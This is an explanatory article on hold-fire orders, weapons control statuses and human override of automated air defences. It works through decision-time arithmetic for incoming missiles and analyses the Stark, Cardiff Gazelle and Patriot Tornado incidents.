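# Human Override and Hold-Fire Control of Autonomous Weapons Under Time Pressure

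## What a hold-fire order is and where it enters an engagement

A hold-fire order is an emergency command to stop shooting. It originated in air defence, where ships, ground batteries and fighters shoot down incoming aircraft, missiles and drones, and where a commander may have only seconds or minutes to notice that a crew has chosen the wrong target. Since the 1980s, some of these defences have been able to fire without a human command for each shot. Whether a commander can stop such a weapon, or stop a missile it has already fired, depends on the crew's prior orders, the quality of the identification, the radio link, the attention of the person at the console, and whether the missile can receive instructions after launch.

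### The steps of an engagement

Take a Patriot battery that is defending an airfield. Patriot is a US Army surface-to-air missile system with a radar, a control station and a set of launchers. An aircraft that nobody expected comes into range. In its field manual on air and missile defence, the U.S. Army (2020) divides what happens next into six actions: surveil, detect, track and identify, evaluate the threat and assign a weapon, engage, and assess. (The other US services use other words for much the same steps.)

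The radar picks up a return. As more returns come in, the system builds a track, a running record of one contact with its position, its speed and, before long, an identity. There is no shot to stop at this stage, but a mistake in the track can persist through every later step.

A human can first stop an engagement at identification. An officer with what the Army calls identification authority decides whether the contact is friendly, neutral or hostile, using criteria that commanders wrote beforehand, and the engagement ends if the officer labels it friendly. An aircraft may count as hostile if it starts to attack, appears to be in an attack posture, or fails to return the right friendly code. The highest headquarters able to manage the engagement normally keeps identification authority, although short-range units usually receive it too.

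If not, the question goes to a commander with engagement authority, meaning the right to order a shot. The Army calls the line of commanders who can hold this right the kill chain. The commander can refuse, or wait for another look. Meanwhile, the crew and their computers work out what the aircraft is heading for and when it will arrive, and match it to a weapon. The choice of weapon can determine whether anyone will be able to stop the shot after launch. Some missiles need support from a ground radar, such as Patriot's, while they fly. A Stinger, a small missile that soldiers fire from the shoulder or from a vehicle, is "fire and forget", meaning it steers itself to the target once it leaves the tube.

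Then the battery fires. The Army uses "engage" to cover everything from the launch (or, with a gun, the trigger pull) to the impact, so the missile's flight is part of the engagement, and for some missiles it is the last chance to intervene. Afterwards the crew assess whether the target is down and whether to shoot again. The number of chances to intervene depends on the method of fire. In shoot-look-shoot, the crew pause after the first missile. In a ripple, missiles leave at set intervals, and a commander can still cancel the second one. In a salvo, two missiles leave almost together. Crews use the salvo when there is too little time for the other two methods, so the engagements with the least time also tend to have the fewest chances to intervene.

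### Standing permissions and emergency orders

Before the aircraft appears, the battery already has a weapons control status. This is a standing permission that the area air defence commander, or a delegated subordinate, declares for a particular area and time. It can cover a weapon system, a block of airspace or a type of aircraft, and it has three levels:

- Weapons free: units may fire at any target that they have not positively identified as friendly.
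- Weapons tight: units may fire only at targets that they have identified as hostile. The Army treats this as the normal status.
- Weapons hold: units may fire only in self-defence or when a proper higher authority orders it.

The difference is clearest with a contact that nobody can identify. The crew may shoot at it under weapons free but not under weapons tight. The status is set before anyone knows what the contact will be.

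None of the three statuses completely bans firing. The U.S. Air Force's *Point Defense of Air Bases* (2025) restates that the right of self-defence is inherent in all rules of engagement and weapon control procedures. A crew under weapons hold may therefore fire on an aircraft they believe is attacking them, so the status does not protect an aircraft that the crew mistakes for an attacker. Whether self-defence includes defending others varies, and commanders normally settle this in special instructions.

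A weapons control status is a general permission. To deal with one contact at one moment, commanders use fire control orders, which they can send by voice or electronically. The Army lists several, and three of them stop something:

| Order | What it stops | Missiles already in flight | Usual purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold fire | Firing, as an emergency measure | Must not intercept, if that is technically possible | To protect friendly aircraft or avoid hitting neutral ones |
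| Cease fire (also "cease engagement") | The firing sequence against one target; the unit may keep tracking it | Continue to the target | To keep two weapon systems from engaging the same track |
| Engage hold | Automatic engagement of one target by a system in automatic mode | Continue to the target | To prevent a redundant second engagement while the first is under way |

The terms are easy to confuse. "Weapons hold" is a standing status, "hold fire" is an emergency order, and "engage hold" is an instruction about one target that applies only to Patriot and to THAAD, the Army's high-altitude defence against ballistic missiles. The definitions may also be out of date, because the Army took most of them from joint doctrine, which was published in a new edition in April 2023, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Summary of Key Changes for AFDP 3-01, Counterair Operations*. The basic tools have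 not changed, however. The Air Force's 2025 advisory still lists weapons control status and fire control orders among the three tools that an air defence commander uses to manage a battle.

A hold-fire order means stopping even a missile that is already in the air, whereas a cease-fire order lets it continue to the target. Commanders usually order "hold fire" because they think the target is friendly. When they order "cease fire", they usually still think the target is an enemy and want to avoid wasting a second weapon on it.

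The order therefore requires something that many weapons cannot do, which is why the words "if technically possible" matter. A crew that has just launched a Stinger can obey "hold fire" only by not launching another, so for the targeted aircraft the result is the same as "cease fire". The same is true of gun rounds. A missile that depends on a ground radar has a connection to the ground, but the crew can use it to stop the missile only if the system was built with an instruction to miss or self-destruct and they send that instruction before impact. A commander cannot predict what the order will achieve without knowing which kind of missile is in the air.

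Making a weapon recallable after launch can make it more expensive and less secure. In *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, gives the example of the Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System, which the US military developed after the 1991 Gulf War to hunt mobile missile launchers. It could fly 70 miles and then search 62 square miles for anything that matched its library of approved targets. According to Work, the Pentagon's leaders worried that the risk of unintended attacks was too high, especially over larger areas and longer searches. A data link would have let an operator decide whether the weapon should continue, but it would also have raised the price and given an enemy something else to attack. The Pentagon never fielded the weapon.

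### Permission, veto and silence

A commander in a hurry may also say nothing, perhaps because they are still thinking, they are busy with another track, or the radio has failed. The mode of control then determines what the battery does.

Control by permission means that the weapon fires only after a human approves. The U.S. Army calls this centralized control, in which the battery requests authorization from a higher headquarters and waits for the answer. Control by veto means that the unit or the weapon fires unless a human intervenes. The Army's version is decentralized control, in which the higher headquarters monitors its units and steps in by exception. Navies have a similar arrangement called command by negation.

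This changes what a hold-fire order has to do. Under permission, a commander who has doubts can withhold approval, and needs "hold fire" only to take back an approval already given. Under veto, the weapon fires unless the commander intervenes, so the intervention has to be both correct and early.

The rule about silence has an exception for when a battery loses voice, data and chat with its headquarters altogether, rather than just hearing nothing over a working link. In the Army, the battery commander then takes full responsibility for firing, under the existing rules of engagement and the weapons control status last in force, instead of waiting for permission that cannot arrive. The Army calls this mode "autonomous operations", which here refers to people who have lost contact with their superiors, not to autonomous weapons. An arrangement that requires permission on paper can therefore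 leave the decision to local judgement when communications fail, which is presumably one of the things an enemy hopes to achieve by jamming.

In practice commanders mix the modes, depending largely on how much time they have. Patriot crews typically engage aircraft on a specific order from the engagement authority. Crews of the Avenger, a vehicle that carries Stinger missiles, more commonly fire on their own visual identification within the standing status. The Army says that Avenger units and the gun systems that shoot down rockets and mortar rounds cannot wait for authorization to pass through the kill chain when they face small drones, rockets and other short-notice threats. It therefore delegates those shots to the lowest level.

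The same distinction applies when the subordinate is a machine. With a human "in the loop", as Work describes it, the system performs one task in the sequence and then waits for the user to act, which gives it permission to continue. With a human "on the loop", the system senses, decides and acts by itself while a person supervises and can veto the action by aborting it.

US forces appear to expect a shift from human-initiated to AI-initiated action. A Bloomberg News report, published by NDTV as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, describes a revision of the general US doctrine on choosing targets, which the Pentagon approved in April 2026. The revised doctrine says that a human initiates actions in current practice and, in a chapter on the future of targeting, forecasts "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official told Bloomberg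 that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The US Department of Defense, in *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system is an autonomous weapon designed to let operators intervene and terminate engagements "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". A weapon can therefore be autonomous even if an operator can override it. The definition of a supervised system requires only that operators be able to stop engagements before the damage becomes unacceptable, so some wrong shots may still occur.

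A semi-autonomous weapon, by contrast, is designed to engage only the individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. A specific group could be a particular flight of enemy aircraft, but not a type of aircraft. According to Work, a human chooses the target of a semi-autonomous weapon before activating it, whereas an autonomous weapon finds its target after a human activates it. With an autonomous weapon, the last required human decision may therefore come before the target has appeared.

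The definition depends on who picks the target, not on whether anyone can recall the shot, but both affect whether a hold-fire order will work. The Department classes fire-and-forget missiles as semi-autonomous if crews use them in a way that makes the missile likely to find only the targets they selected. A Stinger that a soldier aims at one helicopter is therefore semi-autonomous, even though nobody can recall it. A Patriot battery in automatic mode is autonomous, even if its missile still depends on the radar.

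These definitions may not last. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 directed the secretary of defense to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that, according to *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. CSIS wants a wider definition that would treat the whole software-driven kill chain as a weapon system. Tan (2026) favours a more modest update in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*.

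Under the 2023 wording, autonomous weapons are decades old. The US Army introduced Patriot in the 1980s, and the US Navy introduced Aegis, the combat system that runs the air defences of its cruisers and destroyers. Work classes both as human-supervised autonomous weapons because each has an automatic mode for raids too large for operators to handle. Operators can quickly take back control, which matters most when friendly aircraft are nearby.

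The record of these systems, including the mistakes, is therefore evidence about autonomous weapons, though limited evidence. A ship or a battery defends a known place against attack from the air, while a weapon that searches a road for vehicles would have more trouble telling its targets from everything else. The record should be a better guide to what a crew notices in the time they have and whether a commander's order reaches the weapon before it fires.

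### The two errors

Every arrangement described so far balances the risks of two mistakes. One is shooting the wrong target, as when the American cruiser *Gettysburg* shot down a US Navy fighter over the Red Sea in December 2024. The other is failing to shoot a real attacker, who then hits the ship or the airfield. The U.S. Army gives both risks, along with the scarcity of air defence resources, as its reasons for making control of fire a top priority. It says commanders use centralized control to reduce the chance of engaging friendly aircraft, and decentralized control to raise the chance of engaging a hostile one as soon as it comes within range.

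A control arrangement can't be judged by only one of the errors, since a battery could avoid ever hitting an airliner by never firing. The Department of Defense states that minimising failures under its directive means reducing unintended engagements to an acceptable level while still meeting the mission, not "never engaging targets". Better identification or more time can reduce both errors at once, but changing from requiring human permission to allowing a human veto mostly trades one error for the other.

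When commanders choose between control by permission and control by veto, they also choose which mistake a late message will cause. Suppose the correct message takes twenty seconds to reach a battery that has only fifteen. If the battery needs permission to fire, the late message is "engage", and the attacker gets through. If the battery fires unless vetoed, the late message is "hold fire", and the missile has already hit a friendly aircraft.

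## How many seconds a commander has

A deadline like those fifteen seconds depends on how far away the defenders first detect the target and how fast it is coming. A ship's radar can detect a sea-skimming missile only at short range, because radar waves travel in nearly straight lines and the missile stays below the horizon until it is close.

### The arithmetic for a sea-skimming missile

A straight line from an antenna at height h touches the Earth's surface at a distance of roughly √(2Rh), where R is the Earth's radius. The atmosphere bends radar waves slightly downwards, so the radar sees a little further than that. Engineers allow for the bending by using a radius one-third larger than the real one. With h in metres, the distance comes to about 4.12√h kilometres. The target has a horizon of its own, so the two distances add up:

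radar horizon in km ≈ 4.12 × (√antenna height + √target height)

Suppose the antenna is 16 metres above the water and the missile flies at 4 metres. The square roots of these heights are 4 and 2, so the horizon is 24.7 km away. Suppose also that the radar picks up the missile as soon as it appears, and that the ship has to hit it at least 5 km away to avoid the debris. The missile then flies 19.7 km between detection and the last point where the ship can safely hit it.

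At 300 metres per second, a little below the speed of sound, the missile's approach takes 66 seconds. The ship needs 10 seconds to form a track and its interceptor needs another 5.6 to fly out to 5 km, which leaves about 50 seconds to identify the contact and decide. At 900 metres per second, the approach takes 22 seconds and leaves only about 6 for the decision. Tripling the missile's speed cuts the decision time by a factor of about eight because tracking and the interceptor's flight still take the same time.

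These numbers are illustrative, and the assumption about detection is generous. In *Ship Self-Defense Against Air Threats*, a 1993 article from the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, Ousborne warned that detection ranges would be shorter when nearby land reflects radar energy or when the missiles reflect little of it. If the radar in the example first detects the fast missile at 19 km instead of 24.7 km, the commander has no time left to decide.

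### Time to stop a mistake

The 50 seconds are the time available for making a decision. A commander who wants to reverse one has less. An override works only if:

time to notice + time to decide + time to send + time to act < time left before the last point of recall

The time on the right starts to run when the first sign of an error appears, which may be long after detection. Say that noticing takes 3 seconds, deciding 5, sending the order 4 and acting on it 2, for a total of 14. Against the slow missile, the commander can then prevent a launch at the end of the 50 seconds only if the sign appears in the first 36. Against the fast one, the commander can't prevent it at all. (The first two terms vary a good deal between people and tasks, as experiments on human reactions show, and sending takes time even within one group of ships, as the Truman carrier strike group found.)

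The crew can cancel the shot until the interceptor launches, and the incoming missile's range and speed determine how long they can delay the launch. After launch, they can call the interceptor off only if it can still take instructions from the ship. The time they have to do so is the interceptor's flight time minus the time it needs to turn away or destroy itself. In the example, that leaves less than 5.6 seconds.

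Firing early gives a crew more time to recall the interceptor but less time to decide whether to fire. If the ship in the slow case launches as soon as it has a track, the interceptor flies for about 18 seconds and meets the incoming missile 16 km out. The crew loses 50 seconds in which it could have held fire and gains about 12 in which to recall the interceptor, which may not be possible.

They still have a good reason to do it, because if an early shot misses, they have about half a minute to look again and launch another. With the fast missile, there isn't time for this. Even if the first interceptor is launched immediately, the missile is under 8 km away when the interceptor reaches it, and a second interceptor would already have to be in flight.

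### Buying time, and losing it

The same arithmetic gives the effect of changing one assumption at a time:

| Change to the example | Decision time at 300 m/s | Decision time at 900 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50 s | 6 s |
| Track forms in 1 s, not 10 s | 59 s | 15 s |
| Antenna at 25 m, not 16 m | 64 s | 11 s |
| Radar aircraft at 2,500 m above the ship | about 11 min | about 3½ min |
| Four missiles together, two interceptors at a time | 43 s before the first launch | none |
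| Eight missiles together, two interceptors at a time | 19 s before the first launch | none |

Putting the radar on an aircraft helps far more than any change to the ship's mast. Faster processing adds nine seconds in both cases, which more than doubles the decision time against the fast missile. Ousborne expected radar upgrades to cut the time needed to form a track from several seconds to less than one. He also proposed an infrared sensor high on the mast that would, in some conditions, confirm a fast missile at nearly twice the range of the radars then in service.

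Radar range also dominates the Congressional Budget Office's *National Cruise Missile Defense*, which estimates the cost of defending the United States against cruise missiles aimed at targets on land. Breaking Defense's *Costs of Cruise Missile Defense May Top Benefits, Suggests CBO* (2021) quotes the office as calling radar range the most significant factor in how well such a defence works. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, CSIS has proposed radars that bounce signals off the upper atmosphere to detect targets thousands of kilometres further away, which could give hours of warning. That is plausible, since a missile at 300 metres per second needs nearly three hours to cover 3,000 km. But these radars give only a rough picture. A crew can use it to get to their stations and know where to look, but not to identify the contact.

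A ship or battery can also receive a track from another unit that sees the target sooner, but only while the units can communicate. The Patriot battery that shot down a British Tornado over the Gulf region in March 2003 was working alone because its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, FlightGlobal reported.

An attacker can reduce the time a crew has for each missile by sending several at once. According to Ousborne, French and Swedish manufacturers were already describing antiship missiles that could arrive almost together by adjusting their thrust or flying through different waypoints. If one officer has to judge ten slow missiles in 50 seconds, each gets five seconds on average, and an odd track is harder to notice among the other nine. Adding officers helps, but they have to agree on who handles which track.

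It also uses up the ship's fire control channels, the radar channels that guide interceptors. The last two rows of the table assume that each interceptor occupies one of two channels for its whole flight and never misses. The first pair must then hit before the second pair can leave, so the ship has to start shooting earlier. Four fast missiles defeat this ship even if a computer fires the instant each track forms. Removing the human would not save it. It would need more channels, faster tracks or earlier detection. (Newer designs ease the problem by letting one radar support several interceptors in turn.)

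The number of targets in a raid is a poor measure of saturation without the time between them. *USS Carney had ‘seconds’ to respond to anti-ship ballistic missiles* (Nieberg, 2024) reports that in December 2023 the destroyer USS *Laboon*, helped by carrier fighters, shot down seventeen Houthi drones and missiles in the Red Sea. The shootdowns were spread over ten hours, an average of one every 35 minutes. The crew of another destroyer, USS *Carney*, faced nineteen threats on a single day that October. If several arrived within the same minute, the crew had a much harder problem than the daily total suggests.

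### Reaction times in current defences

Published reaction times range from milliseconds to about a minute, and they do not all measure the same thing. The shortest are for Trophy and Iron Fist, which protect armoured vehicles by intercepting rockets and antitank missiles. Both work in milliseconds, according to *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*, an article by Americans for Responsible Innovation, a US group that campaigns on AI policy. Ground systems that defend against rockets and mortar rounds intercept them within seconds of radar detection. Nobody can approve a shot that takes milliseconds, so the human decision for the vehicle systems is whether to switch them on.

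Ships have somewhat longer. *Carney*'s captain, Commander Jeremy Robertson, told reporters that an engagement with an antiship ballistic missile took "anywhere from nine to 20 seconds" from start to finish. In that time his crew had to detect the missile, work out whether it was coming at them and within reach, and make sure that nobody was on deck. Robertson did not break down his estimate, but people were still making the decision to engage, and it must have taken only part of that time. CBS News likewise reported that destroyer crews on the Navy's mission against the Houthis often had only seconds to choose whether to engage and with what.

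Commanders usually had more time against cruise missiles, but not always. Style Magazine's *US warship had close call with Houthi missile in Red Sea*, a reprint of a CNN report, describes one that came within a mile of USS *Gravely* before the ship's automated close-range gun destroyed it. Earlier intercepts had taken place at eight miles or more. At 300 metres per second, a missile covers eight miles in about 43 seconds and one mile in about five. At one mile, a commander would have had little reason to stop the gun and almost no time to do so.

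### When there is more time than the crew believe

The Tornado case is the best test of whether time pressure forced the crew to fire, but published accounts differ on how long the Patriot crew had. Patriot's computer had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes on radar transmissions, and the crew fired in self-defence. Americans for Responsible Innovation says the operator had less than ten seconds between detection and impact. The official inquiry's figure deserves more weight. The UK Ministry of Defence's summary of the inquiry says the crew had about one minute to decide whether to engage, and The Times' *Tornado crew shot down after friend or foe system failed* (2004) also gives 60 seconds.

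If the crew had only ten seconds, they could hardly have done better. If they had a minute, they could have waited, and the board of inquiry thought the system would probably then have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the crew had trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. They also believed that a missile was coming straight at them, and if it had been, waiting to find out would have used up part of that minute. So the time pressure came partly from the system mislabeling the aircraft as a missile.

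A commander usually has more time to respond to aircraft, ships and people than to munitions. An airliner at 10,000 metres rises above the example ship's horizon at 428 km, almost half an hour's flight away, although the radar may lack the power to detect it there. The commander has less time to stop a hostile aircraft, because it can fire a missile long before it reaches the ship and has to be stopped before it gets within firing range. A truck travelling at 15 metres per second takes more than five minutes to cover 5 km, but the commander has less time if someone inside is already aiming an antitank weapon.

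With merchant ships, a commander can have hours to decide whether to approve a shot. In April 2026, the destroyer USS *Spruance* disabled the propulsion of the Iranian-flagged *Touska* after the *Touska*'s crew ignored repeated warnings over six hours, according to a video caption on the *Feb. 24 Red Sea Update* page of CENTCOM, the US military command for the Middle East.

Some munitions need more careful identification than others. A ballistic missile rising from Yemen is unlikely to be an airliner, so a crew with nine seconds may need few of them to identify it. A cruise missile over the United States would fly among civilian aircraft, and the Congressional Budget Office concluded that defenders would have to identify it positively before firing. The office, quoted by ExecutiveGov, said "very little time" would be available, and any delay in identification would badly weaken the defence.

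Speed therefore rules out human approval only in some engagements. Cowen and Williams (2021) take a similar view in *Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?*, an essay for NATO's Joint Air Power Competence Centre. They prefer control by permission to control by veto because having to consent keeps operators engaged, but they make an exception when almost no time is available.

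Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes that US law require at least five seconds between a machine's recommendation to use lethal force and the engagement, with waivers for commanders and exclusions for time-critical defences such as those against incoming munitions. The slow missile in the example would leave ten times that long, and the fast one barely enough. The requirement would have made no difference to the crew that fired on the Tornado, who already had sixty seconds. The exclusion relies on identifying the target correctly, and it might have covered that crew anyway because their computer had labelled the aircraft as an incoming missile.

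When a commander has only a few seconds, much of the thinking has to happen earlier. Ousborne argued that when detection ranges are short and rules of engagement are complicated, operators should manage their weapons through doctrine set in advance rather than react to each threat in real time. The crew then use their six seconds to check whether the contact fits that doctrine.

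## How standing orders decide in advance who may fire

Commanders write this doctrine down as standing orders, which specify who may fire, at what and on what evidence. Weapons control status is one example. Rules of engagement are broader. They specify when a unit may use force at all, what it has to try first, and which decisions it has to refer to a higher commander. Governments also use these rules to control fights they cannot watch.

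### Turning a judgment into a rule

Deciding whether an aircraft is about to attack takes judgment. A standing order replaces as much of that judgment as possible with criteria a crew can check.

Most orders first distinguish hostile acts from hostile intent. A hostile act is an attack or other use of force, and the victim may shoot back. Hostile intent is the threat of an imminent attack, and it allows a crew to shoot first. Crews can see an act but must infer intent from signs such as a course towards the ship, a targeting radar locked on to it, or silence on the radio.

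Orders can also sort aircraft by where and how fast they fly. A commander can assign friendly aircraft a corridor, a band of altitudes or a speed limit, and crews then hold fire on any aircraft that keeps to it. Friendly aircraft don't have to transmit anything, but a damaged one may stray out of the corridor, and an enemy who learns the route can use it.

Then there are warnings. US ships in the Persian Gulf in 1987 had detailed rules for these, which the U.S. Navy (2018) released with its investigation of the attack on the frigate USS *Stark*. A crew first had to ask a potentially hostile or unidentified contact for its identity and intentions. The request had a set wording that included the contact's own course and speed, presumably so that the pilot would know the call was for him. A second message told the contact that it was heading into danger and might face US defensive measures.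 The crew had to send it if the contact:

- did not answer and kept approaching;
- gave its identity, but its intentions were unclear or seemed hostile; or
- gave its identity and claimed harmless intentions, then manoeuvred in a threatening way.

If the warning failed, the rules required the crew to try something else to get the contact's attention: "Do not stop after just one step."

Orders also name the people who may fire. *Stark*'s captain had qualified a tactical action officer in writing to run the ship's defence from its combat information center, the room with the radar screens and weapon consoles. The executive officer, the ship's second-in-command, could take over the defence in an emergency.

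Finally, nothing stated in or omitted from the Gulf rules was to stop a commander from defending the ship against an attack or the imminent threat of one. The rules made protecting the ship a responsibility as well as a right, and added, "We do not want, nor intend, to absorb a first attack." Like the self-defence exception to weapons hold, this clause restores some of the judgment that the rest of the order removed, because someone on the ship has to decide whether a threat is imminent.

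### The contact that stays unknown

Warnings help identify only the contacts that respond, and a friendly pilot may have a broken radio or be listening to another frequency. Every standing order therefore has to cover contacts that are still unknown when time runs out. Weapons free permits firing on them, while weapons tight forbids it.

The choice depends on the chance that the contact is hostile, p, and on the harm from each mistake. Call the harm from shooting a friendly or neutral aircraft F, and the harm from letting an attacker through H. Firing has the lower expected harm when:

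p > F / (F + H)

Suppose that an attacker would kill 37 people on the ship, and that the contact, if friendly, is a helicopter carrying four. Firing is then the better bet if the chance of an attack is above 4/41, or about 10%. If the contact could instead be an airliner with 290 people on board, the threshold is 290/327, or about 89%. (This counts only lives, and assumes that the shot works and that an attacker would otherwise hit the ship.)

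Whoever sets the weapons control status has in effect made the choice for every unknown contact in the area, using an estimate of p that may be days old. Nobody does this calculation at a console, so the estimate can become wrong without anyone noticing. If most unknown contacts are enemy aircraft one week and friendly helicopters start flying without transponders the next, p falls but the order stays the same.

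A radio warning helps because it can change p before anyone shoots. A pilot who turns away is less likely to be attacking, and one who ignores two calls and keeps coming is more likely to be. The warning takes time, and it may also reveal the ship's position to an enemy.

### USS *Stark*

On the evening of 17 May 1987, during the Iran-Iraq War, an Iraqi Mirage fighter hit USS *Stark* with two Exocet antiship missiles, killing 37 of the ship's crew. The crew knew the aircraft was Iraqi but did not know what its pilot intended. A US radar plane was tracking the fighter, and the destroyer USS *Coontz* had repeatedly radioed that it was Iraqi and was flying a typical ship attack profile.

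The Navy's investigation reconstructed the last minutes:

| Local time | The Iraqi aircraft | *Stark*'s crew |
|---|---|---|
| 21:02 | Is on course to pass about 4 nautical miles from the ship | A radar operator reports this to the tactical action officer |
| 21:03 | Is 43 nautical miles away | The operator asks to send the standard warning, and the officer answers "No, wait" |
| 21:05 | Turns towards the ship at 32.5 nautical miles | Nobody notices the turn |
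| 21:07 | Fires the first missile | The officer notices the turn, sends for the captain and orders warnings |
| 21:08 | Fires the second missile | The operator twice asks the pilot to identify himself |
| 21:09 | Both missiles hit | A technician locks a fire control radar on to the aircraft, but nobody has ordered a shot |

By the time the crew asked the pilot who he was, his first missile was already in the air.

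The rules did not stop *Stark*'s crew from acting sooner. Rear Admiral Grant Sharp, who led the investigation, found the rules sufficient for the ship to defend itself "without absorbing the first hit", according to the U.S. Naval Institute, a professional association. The Los Angeles Times' *Navy Panel Stresses Safety After Stark Attack* quotes him as saying that the ship's combat system would also have been sufficient if the crew had used it properly.

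Three days earlier, the crew of *Coontz* had shown how the rules could work. When an Iraqi Mirage came within 39 miles, they asked it to identify itself. While waiting for an answer, they turned the ship to give its weapons a clear line of fire, put a missile on the launcher and armed the chaff launcher to decoy incoming missiles. The Exocet's nominal range was 38 nautical miles, so they called at about the last moment before the aircraft could fire. If the tactical action officer on *Stark* had said yes at 21:03, his crew would have called slightly earlier than that. But the pilot who approached *Coontz* never turned towards the ship, so the precautions may not have been what kept it safe.

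The U.S. Naval Institute explains *Stark*'s inaction by saying that "Authority, however, does not equal expectation." Iraq was practically an ally. Its air force had flown 330 similar missions in nine months and struck 40 ships, none of them US warships. The US command in the Gulf worried more about mines and political incidents, and shooting down an Iraqi aircraft by mistake would have been a serious one. This explains well why a crew would not shoot, but less well why they would not make a radio call, which could hardly have embarrassed anyone. The crew had also heard in a February briefing that a deliberate attack was unlikely but an indiscriminate one was a significant danger.

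The Iraqi pilot was apparently following a standing rule too. The Los Angeles Times (1987) reported that Iraq considered any ship hostile if it was in a zone that Iran had closed to foreign shipping, and that the pilot felt sure his target was inside it. US officials put *Stark* 10 to 15 nautical miles outside the zone, and the Navy's investigation put it 20 miles outside. Under a rule like Iraq's, a navigation error is enough to make a neutral ship a target.

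US rules did not change at once. Four days after the attack, The Press' *U.S. Navy begins inquiry into Stark incident* (1987) reported Admiral Bernsen as saying that his ships were on heightened alert under the same rules and were not there "to shoot down aircraft indiscriminately". Commanders in the Gulf later received revised rules as a direct result of the attack. According to another U.S. Naval Institute article, these clarified their authority to take protective measures against hostile intent. If Sharp was right that the old rules already gave commanders enough authority, the revision mainly changed how their superiors expected them to use it.

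In April 1988, President Reagan widened the rules again, allowing US captains to answer a distress call from a neutral tanker under attack nearby. They had previously had to ignore attacks on neutral ships, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Authorizes Defense of Neutral Ships in Gulf*. That month, an admiral told Stars and Stripes (1988) that reluctance to shoot was a bigger problem than a trigger-happy commander. Less than three months later, the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, Iran Air 655, although its crew's misidentification of the aircraft also played a part.

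### The Gazelle over East Falkland

The crew of the British destroyer HMS *Cardiff* made the opposite mistake five years before *Stark*. On the night of 6 June 1982, during the Falklands War, they shot down a British Army Gazelle helicopter and killed all four people on board.

*Cardiff* was off the coast of East Falkland to shell targets in support of British troops. The crew also had orders to deter or destroy Argentine aircraft trying to use the airfield at Port Stanley, and a few nights earlier they had engaged one. They now detected a contact over the island. A defence minister later summarised the board of inquiry's findings in a written answer printed in Hansard (1987), the official record of the British Parliament. The crew assessed the contact as Argentine, and probably as an aeroplane, for reasons that all had innocent explanations:

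| What the crew knew | What they took it to mean | The explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody had forecast a friendly flight | No British aircraft was there | The army's 5 Infantry Brigade did not have to report flights on its own tasks in its own airspace |
| The contact sent no IFF reply | It was not British | The helicopter's IFF was off because it interfered with other British weapon systems |
| It was heading towards Port Stanley on a route that Argentine aircraft had used | It was going to the airfield | It was taking spares and a technician to a radio relay station that *Cardiff*'s crew did not know about |

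The first two reasons both came from the army's failure to tell the navy what its helicopters were doing, so they supported each other less than they seemed to. The crew treated a lack of information as evidence that the aircraft was hostile.

*Cardiff*'s crew were also following their orders. The minister said that they fired "in accordance with the approved criteria for engaging such contacts". The board blamed no individual and found errors among army and navy staffs at all levels. The area covered by *Cardiff*'s missiles overlapped the land where army helicopters flew on their brigade's authority, and neither staff had realised in time what that meant.

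The board had little doubt that *Cardiff* would have held fire if the Gazelle's IFF had been on. But fewer than half of the land force's helicopters carried IFF, so a rule that relied on it would have endangered those without it.

A hold-fire order could not have saved the Gazelle, because nobody had a reason to send one. The brigade was in contact with the helicopter until the missile hit, according to an earlier ministerial answer in Hansard (1986), but did not know that a British ship was about to fire. *Cardiff*'s crew did not know the helicopter was there.

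That evening, Rear Admiral Sandy Woodward, who commanded the British carrier group, changed the default to weapons tight for contacts over East Falkland flying slower than 200 knots and below 2,000 feet. An unknown contact that flew like a helicopter was no longer a target, even though it might be Argentine. Woodward acted on a suspicion. The government did not tell the families until 1986 that *Cardiff* had probably fired the missile, partly because scientists had wrongly ruled this out in 1982.

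### How orders decay

A standing order that is sound when a commander signs it can become unreliable within a few weeks, partly because crews stop following it as written. *Stark*'s watch expected the Mirage to fly past, as Iraqi aircraft usually did, and had organised themselves to collect data for the report they would have to file. Neither of their two radio calls used the required wording. Both left out the aircraft's course and speed, and the first did not ask about intentions.

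Crews can also believe in rules that don't exist. Some of *Stark*'s crew wrongly thought they had to be in an approved gunnery area to fire the ship's close-range antimissile gun for training or calibration. The crew had not fired it for training since 22 March.

People may also hold different versions of an order, even on the same ship. *Stark*'s captain believed he had set readiness Condition III Yellow. The tactical action officer and the weapons control officer believed it was Condition III White, so the weapons control console was not ready for use. In the Falklands, the navy assumed that army helicopters had their IFF on, but the army had told its crews to switch it off.

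The army's instruction also did not reach everyone who needed it. Switching off their IFF solved a real problem for the soldiers, but a ship's crew who had not heard about it could misinterpret the lack of a signal. The Gulf rules changed at least twice in the year after the attack on *Stark*, and each new version had to reach every ship and every watch. A crew that missed one could not have told from their old copy that the rules had changed.

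### Whether to decide in advance

The main argument for standing orders is that the people who write them have time to consult lawyers and intelligence staff and to weigh the risk of starting a war, which a captain with 50 seconds can hardly do. They can also make sure that two ships treat the same contact in the same way. The usual objection is that they can only write rules for situations they foresee.

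The Gazelle supports this reply, because the people who approved *Cardiff*'s criteria did not foresee a British helicopter flying unannounced, with its IFF off, towards Port Stanley. *Stark* doesn't support it. The Gulf rules had already addressed the danger and specified the words to use, and Iraqi aircraft had flown two more ship attack profiles that morning. The order failed because the people who had to apply it did not see that it applied.

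Giving the crew more discretion would not obviously have helped in either case. *Stark*'s officers already had discretion and used it to wait. *Cardiff*'s crew would have had the same false picture of the situation whatever their orders were, though they might have been slower to act on it.

It is better to choose the default for unknown contacts carefully and write down which events would make it out of date. Commanders cannot foresee every flight, but they can say that permission to fire on unknown contacts lapses when a friendly unit moves into the area or when anyone switches off IFF. Someone then has to watch for those events and tell every ship and battery. This matters even more when the criteria are programmed into a machine, because the machine will keep applying them until someone changes them.

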